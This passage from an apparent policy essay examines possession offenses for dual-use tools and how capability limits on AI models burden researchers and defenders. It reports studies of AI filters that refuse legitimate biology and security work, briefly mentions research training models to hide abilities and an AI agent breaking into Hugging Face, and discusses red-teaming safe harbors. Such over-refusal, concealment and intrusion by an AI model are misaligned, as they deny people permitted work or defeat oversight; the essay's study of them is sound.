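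Three people took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court. One ran a company that tested clients' security, one taught computer science and gave hacking tools to his students, and one used the Linux operating system, which often comes with such tools. In May 2009 a panel of the court refused to hear their complaints because none of them faced a real risk of prosecution, but its reasoning favored them. A program falls under the section only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed crimes and showed that intention outwardly. A program that is merely suitable for such crimes, or even especially suitable, does not qualify. The company also handled malware that does meet this test, but the panel said its staff would still commit no offense, because they worked with their clients' consent and were not preparing a crime.

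The ruling protects security professionals better than the statute's text does, but that protection depends on how judges read the statute. A person with actual malware is protected only because prosecutors cannot show a criminal plan. This protection is strong at trial but weaker when police find the files.

The German court held that suitability for crime, however great, does not make a program a criminal tool. Capability-based limits on AI, by contrast, test little besides suitability. One can defend the difference by pointing to the scale of harm, since a password cracker cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. But a legislature that made it an offense to possess a model above a capability threshold would give up the distinction between programs suitable for crime and criminal tools, which has kept hacking-tool laws tolerable.

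### When purpose is hard to prove

Purpose requirements also protect suppliers who deliberately avoid asking how their products will be used. British police have complained about people who build hidden compartments into vans, or sell pill presses, but stay out of the smuggling and drug dealing that follow. The Home Office's *Possession offence draft impact assessment* (2022) set out two versions of a new offense the government proposed that year.

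One version would have applied to a list of articles, such as hidden vehicle compartments, digital templates for 3D-printed gun parts, pill presses and "sophisticated encrypted communication devices." It would have covered anyone with reasonable grounds to suspect that the article would be used in a serious crime. The Home Office acknowledged that people who had suspected nothing could be convicted, but argued that the listed articles were so closely tied to serious crime that holders ought to be alert. The other version would have applied to any article, including computer programs, but only if the accused had actually suspected the criminal use.

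The assessment estimated that the offense would cost police and prisons about £85 million over ten years. It gave no figure for the crime the offense would prevent or for the cost to legitimate businesses, the two numbers most needed to judge a ban on a dual-use item. It forecast some cost to businesses but lacked the data to estimate it, and it predicted that a list might deter some people from making or buying the articles legitimately.

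Parliament passed a version of the offense in the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025. It covers hidden compartments, 3D-printing templates for guns, pill presses and encapsulators, which fill drug capsules. The list no longer includes encrypted phones, which many law-abiding people want. It is a crime to possess a listed article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of its use in a serious crime, and the maximum sentence is five years. The accused has a defense if he neither intended nor suspected the criminal use, and he bears only an evidential burden, as in English drug cases.

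The final text is fairer than the version first proposed in 2022. Suspicious circumstances are enough to charge someone, but a holder who honestly suspected nothing should be acquitted. The offense still lets police arrest a hobbyist because of circumstances that he then has to explain. It did not take effect when the Act became law, because ministers have to bring it into force separately. Parliament has since gone further with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which bans electronic devices that thieves use to steal vehicles, as well as SIM farms, which hold many SIM cards and let fraudsters send scam texts in bulk.

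The Home Secretary can also amend the list without a new Act, using a delegated power described in the Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2026). To add an article, the Home Secretary must consider that there is a significant risk of its use in serious crime, and must first consult the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Act already treats information as an article, since it covers 3D-printing templates, which are files. The Home Secretary could apparently add a class of AI models the same way. Possessing such a model would then be an offense only in suspicious circumstances, a condition that a bare capability threshold lacks.

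### A defense of reasonable excuse

Information is the clearest example of the problem, since a bomb manual is useful to historians, police trainers and curious people as well as bombers. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, the information offense that Lee criticizes, covers collecting or possessing information of a kind "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an ..." Once the accused raises a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it.

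Read literally, section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, which criminalizes possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, covers railway timetables. The House of Lords narrowed the offense in *R v G and J* (2009). The information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes maps, timetables and other everyday items. Prosecutors must also prove that the accused knew he had the document and what kind of information it contained.

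The Lords took a strict view of what counts as an excuse. G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected notes on explosives and a map of an army reserve center. He said he collected them to annoy the prison staff, and a psychiatrist attributed his behavior to his illness. The Lords held that his illness might explain what he did but could not make his excuse reasonable. The strict view has some merit, because if any purpose other than terrorism were enough, a safe-breaker studying explosives would be acquitted. But it also means that a person who is no danger to anyone can be guilty because a jury finds his reason odd.

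The greater weakness of allowing an excuse as a defense is that it doesn't prevent an arrest. In 2008, Rizwaan Sabir was a master's student researching terrorism at the University of Nottingham, and had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from an American government website. Police arrested him and held him for nearly a week before releasing him without charge, and he later received a £20,000 settlement. He had about as good an excuse as anyone could, and would presumably have won at trial.

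When Parliament extended the offense in 2019 to cover viewing material online, it responded to this sort of worry by specifying that reasonable excuses include journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information. Other excuses are possible, but someone who reads a manual out of curiosity must hope that a jury finds curiosity reasonable. The hobbyist under Japan's lock-pick law is in much the same position.

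A reasonable-excuse defense would probably be the easiest way to soften a ban on possessing a dangerous AI model. University researchers would easily qualify. It would be less clear whether independent testers, students and enthusiasts did, because they tend to work without an employer to vouch for them. They are also the least able to pay for a lawyer while the police examine their computers.

### Approved people and approved research

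An exemption granted in advance avoids that uncertainty. The most developed example is the American rules on *select agents*, the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress told the health department in 1996 to list dangerous agents and set procedures for moving them between laboratories. These first rules had little effect on laboratories that already had anthrax.

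That changed after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in the fall of 2001. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, was the first of these laws to address possession. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarize the act as making it illegal to possess any biological agent "for any inappropriate reason." Under the statute, the type and quantity must be reasonably justified by protective, research or other peaceful purposes, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register.

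The 2001 law also bars "restricted persons" from possessing listed agents, whatever their reason. These include people with serious criminal records, citizens of certain countries who are not permanent U.S. residents, and any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance. The gun law that Ali Hemani successfully challenged uses the same phrase. His argument relied on the Second Amendment, which does not protect possession of anthrax, so it would not help a microbiologist who smokes marijuana.

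One of the first people charged was Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut. While clearing out a broken laboratory freezer, he found vials of tissue from a cow that had died of anthrax in the 1960s, and moved two of them to another freezer instead of destroying them. He was not suspected of terrorism. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a biological agent without a justified purpose, then agreed to drop the case in return for community service. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among leading American bioscientists during these first prosecutions.

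Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, fared worse. In 2003 he told his university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. A jury acquitted him of lying to the agents and of smuggling samples into the country, but convicted him over a shipment to Tanzania and on 44 counts concerning money from research contracts. He received two years in prison. The contract charges were unrelated to the danger of plague, and prosecutors probably would not have looked for them if he had worked on something else.

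Lists of approved people and agents also go out of date. According to Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, Valley fever, a lung disease, strikes 50,000 people a year. John Galgiani, who directed a center for studying it at the University of Arizona, wanted to find out why it had become epidemic in the south of the state, but the required security clearance halted the research. The fungus that causes the disease grows wild in the soil there, so a terrorist could dig it up more easily than Galgiani could get clearance to study it. Regulators took the fungus off the select-agent list in 2012.

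A list can also be too short. The program's list covers synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that it extends only to whole genomes, so shorter dangerous sequences are not covered. A precise list makes the rules clear to researchers, but also to people trying to evade them.

Besides vetting people, officials review certain experiments in advance, such as making a listed germ resistant to the drugs doctors would use against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* reports that researchers sent 618 proposals for review between 2006 and 2013. Officials found that 91 were restricted experiments, approved 31 of these because the safety measures were good enough, and refused 60. The other 527 needed no special permission, which suggests that researchers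 were either very cautious or unsure what the rule covered. Review restricts a laboratory less than a ban on having the germ would, since a laboratory that is refused loses only that project and keeps its samples.

### What the pathogen rules cost

The best measurement of how such rules affect lawful work comes from a study of scientific publishing. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted the papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws, and the researchers and institutions that produced them. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent.

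The field grew instead of collapsing. More papers appeared each year, more researchers wrote them, and more newcomers joined. Networks of collaborating institutions also grew, and research did not become concentrated in a few powerful laboratories. But there were two bad signs. Turnover among authors increased, which did not happen in the comparison group, and the cost of a paper rose two- to fivefold.

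The scale of that rise is easiest to see in papers per million dollars of US research funding. The anthrax figures come from Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, and the Ebola figures from Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Dividing a million dollars by each figure gives a rough cost per paper.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
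|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | about $59,000 | about $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | about $71,000 | about $167,000 |

The ratio for *Klebsiella* hardly changed, so a general decline in the productivity of biology does not explain the fall. But the laws arrived at the same time as a surge in government money for biodefense, which *Klebsiella* research did not receive. A surge in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar by itself, because laboratories spend on buildings and equipment years before they publish, and the extra money goes to less experienced teams. Some defense research may never reach a journal. The study cannot separate these effects from the cost of compliance, so the fivefold increase is better read as an upper estimate of the rules' effect on anthrax research. The number of papers also does not show whether the work was good or whether the rules stopped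 a theft.

Interviews suggest, however, that the rules burdened researchers. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that all the researchers she spoke to complained about paperwork, which included recording exact volumes when they moved droplets between containers in the same laboratory. Some said their work took twice as long. Others had diverted research money to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that clearance to enter a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 and that newcomers now waited six to nine months. Her laboratory had been trying for nine months to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

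Some of that burden came from institutions' own rules rather than the two laws. Hensley mentioned that the Army had added its own rules, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* confirms that several government agencies run stricter programs than the general regulation requires. Institutions that fear a scandal, or a prosecution like Butler's, have reason to go further than the law requires.

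The evidence on foreign collaboration is also mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but in the published results, joint work between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola. It shrank only for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules directly affected that research least, so either something else caused the decline or the rules made people nervous about legal work.

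Later work has considered what society lost. *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 review, cites a warning by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might hold back vaccines and treatments, leaving people more exposed to the diseases on the list. The argument is plausible, and it matters a good deal for any dual-use tool or material when the people best able to protect against its harms are also its users. Nobody has measured the effect, because databases don't record vaccines that researchers never developed.

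### Britain's planned defense for security researchers

Britain is now trying to add an exemption of this kind to its hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act. Section 3A lets researchers own hacking tools, but the Act also forbids unauthorized access to a computer, whatever the motive. A researcher who tests a stranger's website to warn its owner of a flaw can therefore commit a crime with a tool she lawfully owns.

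On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" to protect researchers who meet certain safeguards. The CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025) welcomed this as a breakthrough after years of lobbying. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a committee debate the following February in which opposition politicians proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a defense within a year.

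The government announced its reform in the May 2026 King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but the details disappointed the people who had asked for it. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real, although system owners usually want proof before they act. Only British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000 have that accreditation.

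The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, which it plans to put in a National Security Bill, and had to balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that a broad defense would protect criminals. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are all less restrictive and have reported no trouble convicting hackers. This argument has some merit, but it comes from companies that would benefit from a broader defense. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that tying the defense to certificates would favor big companies and "criminalise the individual, not the act."

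Accredited researchers would also have to carry out the tests personally. Security companies already use AI agents to look for flaws, but the plan does not address whether a test run by a researcher's agent would count as the researcher's own. If it would not, the defense could be out of date before it becomes law.

Lists of approved holders work better for anthrax than for hacking tools. Only a limited number of laboratories have any reason to keep anthrax, officials can inspect all of them, and a biologist without a registered laboratory loses little by not having it. Useful work on software flaws is spread among companies, academics and amateurs who are unknown to any approving body. AI models can resemble either case. A company that keeps its strongest model on its own servers can admit vetted users one by one, as the US government allowed Anthropic to do with about 100 institutions in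 June 2026. Once a model's weights are public, its lawful users are as scattered as those who work on software flaws, and restricting possession to approved holders would make most of them offenders.

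## What capability limits cost AI researchers and defenders

The burden of the pathogen rules was hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed in biology after 2001. Some of the burdens of limits on AI are easier to measure, because researchers can send a model a set of legitimate requests and count how many it refuses. Few of these limits are laws, and most are filters and access rules that companies adopted themselves, sometimes under pressure from a government. But a law that restricted the same abilities would burden the same people.

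Evaluators have to bring out a model's dangerous abilities to measure them. Academic safety researchers study how models go wrong, often by retraining them. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, for example, trained models to hide an ability. Defenders try to find software flaws before attackers do, and some biologists study the toxins and viruses that a weapon maker would want. Developers of open-weight models mainly need the freedom to publish a capable model.

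| Who | What would stop the work | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Filters that only the company can switch off, or a refusal to share unreleased models | Private access on the company's terms |
| Academic safety researchers | A ban on publishing or keeping weights | Older or smaller open-weight models, if the ban spares them |
| Defenders | Filters on security work, or withdrawal of a hosted model | Vetted-access programs, or an open-weight model on their own machines |
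| Biologists | Filters on biology | Weaker models, or a program for verified scientists |
| Open-weight developers | A ban on release, or a low limit on training compute | Selling access to a hosted model, which outsiders cannot inspect or modify |

### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Companies limit hosted models mainly by training them to decline harmful requests and by running *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block any that look dangerous.

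*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents refuse routine and hazardous biology tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenom. The team ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Across the combinations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

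Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. The experts wrote the hazardous tasks to escape notice, which makes that comparison less damning. The correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates is more telling. Stricter systems refused more of both kinds of task and were not much better at telling them apart. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

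The researchers do not count every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, since some of that work could be misused. Several of them also work for companies that sell tools to biologists and would benefit from fewer refusals. Still, a biologist could hardly rely on a system that refuses 74% of tasks taken from published papers.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 leading models on biology questions, is more encouraging. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions, and the results suggest that a company can make its model refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. The two studies are compatible because answering a question is a single step and a research task has many. If a filter wrongly stops 2% of steps, a task with 20 steps has about a one in three chance of failing.

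Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would also block much beneficial work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that beneficial and harmful work can look alike. Research on snake venom, for example, led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Requests that the classifier blocks go to a weaker model. In August the company retrained the classifier, which reduced these handovers by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic now has a program that gives verified life scientists its models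 with looser biology safeguards.

The most detailed evidence on security work comes from a student competition. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, if vague or watered-down answers count as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs.

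The models also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized, compared with 11.6% of the others. Attackers can make the same claim, and a model can't check it. Judging from the overall rates, only about 140 requests included such a claim, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

Filters on AI models still block some defensive work. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators had to submit large volumes of real attack commands for analysis, but the filters on the leading hosted models blocked these requests. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving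 the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some security researchers were already leaving restricted American models for open ones.

The reporters Soni and Singh write that companies are wary of loosening their filters because attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had posed as defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. A company using this scheme would still refuse some defenders, but it would have to decide how many such refusals to accept.

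### What defenders lost in June 2026

The Commerce Department's June order deprived defenders of Fable 5 for 18 days and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against it that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories complained that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders," as quoted in Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). They asked the government to consult industry and academics, make rules through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

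Judging by the letter's own argument, Fable seems to have been the smaller loss. The signatories said Fable's protections against hacking were so aggressive that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. Losing a model that refuses much security work does little harm to people who do that work, though many of them also write ordinary code. Mythos mattered more, but only a limited group of approved organizations had it.

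Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is roughly 1,000 a day, so two weeks without the model might have delayed about 15,000 discoveries if the members had found nothing by other means. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey by Anthropic, which has an interest in reporting a large number, although the company considers it an undercount.

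A delay in finding a flaw does harm only if somebody would otherwise have fixed it in time. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues strongly against the shutdown in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that an early version of Mythos had found. But of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 open-source projects by late May, the projects had patched only 97, or about 6%. Krikorian accepts that the shortage is of people to sort and repair flaws. A two-week pause probably made little difference to projects with a long backlog, while a well-staffed team like Firefox's lost more.

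The lasting harm may come from what companies did to avoid another order. Axios reported fears that American developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. After Fable returned with its new filter, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging, which the filter interrupts more often, "is the daily work of defense," and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos. Nobody has measured how many attacks succeeded because of the shutdown or the filter, so the claim that they weakened American security remains a reasonable guess.

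### Evaluators and AI researchers

Fable 5's filters also interfered with attempts to measure the model's abilities. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and still set a record of 53%. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable a set of graduate-level science questions, using a setting that passes refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pair scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Neither score measures Fable's knowledge of science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second penalizes Fable for questions it never tried.

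This problem is worse for people who test models for dangerous abilities, since filters are meant to stop the questions they ask. They need a version of the model without safeguards, and if the weights are secret, only the developer can supply it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has had such access. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

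That access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The December results show that OpenAI did cooperate on at least two models. Any capability-based limit depends on somebody running such tests, so a ban on having a dangerous model would block the tests it relies on unless it exempted evaluators.

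Some of Anthropic's filters restrict AI research. One targets *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. When Fable launched, it told users when it had passed their request to a weaker model, unless the distillation filter was the reason. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, AI researchers saw this as an attempt to mislead users and hold back open-source work. Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible within two days. Another filter covers "frontier LLM development," according to Anthropic's help pages. Customers may have to pay for requests that these two filters block, although Anthropic doesn't charge for requests that some other filters stop immediately. Distillation lets rivals copy a model cheaply, so these filters protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence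 that they improve safety.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Some researchers would accept restrictions on their own field. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers asked about red lines for this automation, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them.

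The researchers were divided on red lines, but almost all of them favored transparency measures, such as reports on how far a company has automated its research. A former employee of a leading AI company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." Even supporters of red lines thought that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, would become a worse measure of the danger over time, while a vague limit would be hard to apply. They also thought that governments could not verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Some researchers feared that limits would block useful work if imposed early and be pointless if imposed late.

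This is evidence of which arguments informed people find persuasive, but weak evidence of how common each view is. The team invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One person developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions. Researchers also have a personal stake in avoiding bans on their work. But their preference for reporting duties over bans matches the approach of California's and New York's laws. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer also expected companies to reserve models that automate research for internal use. If they are right, outside researchers will lose access to the strongest models whether or not a legislature acts.

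### Open-weight models and Moonshot's built-in limit

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot filter requests afterwards or vary access by user, but it can still limit what the model learns. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it left out material about cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

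Kimi K3.1 Pro kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would have gained without the limit, but its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Everyone who downloads the model bears that loss, including a company like Hugging Face that wants an open-weight model because hosted ones refuse to help. A test of attacking ability doesn't measure how much worse the model became at defense. A critic of possession offenses would still consider this limit mild, because it leaves users free to have the model and makes nobody a suspect.

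A ban on release would take away much more, and governments seemed to be considering such restrictions in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, and Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that China was considering limits on exporting its own. But China's draft rules, published in October, exempted technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A ban would leave academics who study models by retraining them with only whatever older weights it spared.

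### Who gets into vetted-access programs

Companies reply that legitimate users can keep most of the benefit if they prove who they are. This is a good answer to the problem in the student competition, where the models could not check claims of authorization, because a company can check them in advance and then loosen the safeguards for approved users.

OpenAI began its program for security work in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later it expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also introduced a more permissive model after partners complained of refusals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the model went first to vetted security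 vendors, organizations and researchers.

According to Reuters, Anthropic reorganized its own programs into three tiers in October. The Defense tier covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The Specialized tier is for a small group of organizations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government.

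The Defense tier is fairly accessible to independent researchers. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* confirms that individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. But Reuters describes the eligible researchers as those with a record of reporting flaws, which beginners don't have. Only organizations can apply for the Red Team tier. A freelance tester therefore cannot join alone, even with a client's written consent, which Germany's Constitutional Court treated as what makes such work lawful.

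People without direct access can use products built on the restricted model. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that Mythos 5 was available through its Claude Security product and that the company was starting a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Access through the product should help a small company that wants its code checked, but it helps a researcher studying a new kind of attack much less, because the researcher needs to direct the model freely.

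The reply is weakest for foreign researchers. Before the June shutdown, Glasswing had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, among them Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (RTTNews, *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*). When the government let Mythos return, it went first to about 100 institutions in the United States. The foreign members, which had already passed Anthropic's vetting, lost access because of where they were from.

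OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By September, the government's trusted-partner program, which offers companies early access to new models, was in high demand and poorly understood, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

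A rule against foreign users would also burden the users it allows. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people sign up for AI services with an email address, without stating their citizenship. Enforcing the rule would therefore require checking everyone's identity, much as California's lock-pick law requires every buyer's name and address.

Vetted access probably keeps most of the benefit for large American organizations and for individual defenders with a track record. Figures on how many applicants the companies reject, and from which countries, would show how far the benefit extends beyond them. Everyone else would mainly rely on open-weight models, so vetted access is a much weaker justification for a law that bans those models too.

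### Legal protection for good-faith testing

AI companies' terms often forbid attempts to make a model produce harmful output. An outside researcher who is allowed to use a model may therefore lose her account or be sued for testing its safeguards, even if she does so to report weaknesses. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

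The idea came from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. In 2022 the US Justice Department also told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. AI testers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, but in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that their difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from the rule.

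Two years later, protection for researchers still depends mainly on each company. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The same month, Maldonado asked Congress for legal safe harbors for research by universities, small AI developers and small businesses. That list omits unaffiliated individuals, who are the most likely to fall outside vetted-access programs. Britain has begun to write protection for approved testers into law, but only for testing related to AI-generated child abuse images.

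A company's promise not to sue testers covers only its own claims and cannot protect them from prosecution. If a legislature made it a crime to possess a dangerous model, it would have to write protection for testers into the statute. Good protection would depend on what testers did, such as reporting the flaw privately and taking no more data than necessary, and would not require them to have an employer or a certificate.

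### Free speech, research papers and weights

American researchers can also argue that some limits violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it likely protects academic research and the algorithms behind models, but not the weights. Although they favor government approval before release and consider classifying dangerous AI research a sound policy, they expect classification to face serious difficulty in court. An order not to publish research is a *prior restraint*, which courts presume to be unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

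The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

The law on software is less settled. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version that machines run. The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects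 source code.

Weights look more like object code, because no one can read billions of numbers and a computer uses them to produce answers. The best argument for treating weights as speech is that scientists study them with software that looks for patterns inside a model, and publish them so that others can check their results. Even if a court accepted that argument, it might still uphold limits on weights. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the government was regulating what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people attack computer networks. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether weights are speech.

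Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government require approval before a model's release, if the process has procedural protections like those the Supreme Court required of film censors. Under such a rule, a researcher might need approval to post a model's weights but could freely publish a paper explaining how she trained it. A well-funded laboratory could build its own version from the paper, but for a student, a small company or a lone criminal, the paper would be a poor substitute for the weights.

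## The British offense of possessing an AI model made for child abuse images

Most of the limits on AI described so far bind companies, and few make it a crime just to have a model. In sections 72 to 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British Parliament has now created an offense of possessing an AI model made for producing sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offense applies to anyone with such a file on a laptop, so it is a direct test of the objections to possession offenses.

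### What the offense covers

A person commits the offense by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone made or adapted for that use. The Act calls such a thing a CSA image-generator. The wording is nearly the same in section 72 for England and Wales, section 73 for Northern Ireland and section 74 for Scotland.

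The offense refers to a "thing" rather than to AI, and a "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are information in electronic form, and so is a small file that changes how a general image model behaves. The government added "service" in March 2026. According to Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament's debates, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed this because AI often runs in the cloud and never reaches the user's machine.

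The images include photographs of children and *pseudo-photographs*, which are computer-made images that look like photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they also include certain other images, such as drawings, but the Scottish offense leaves these out.

The offense is one of simple possession. Prosecutors have to prove that the model was made to create child abuse images, but not that the holder planned to use it. A company director who consents to the offense or connives at it is guilty along with the company. A sentence of at least 12 months puts the offender on the sex offenders' register in England, Wales and Scotland.

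### Defenses the accused must prove

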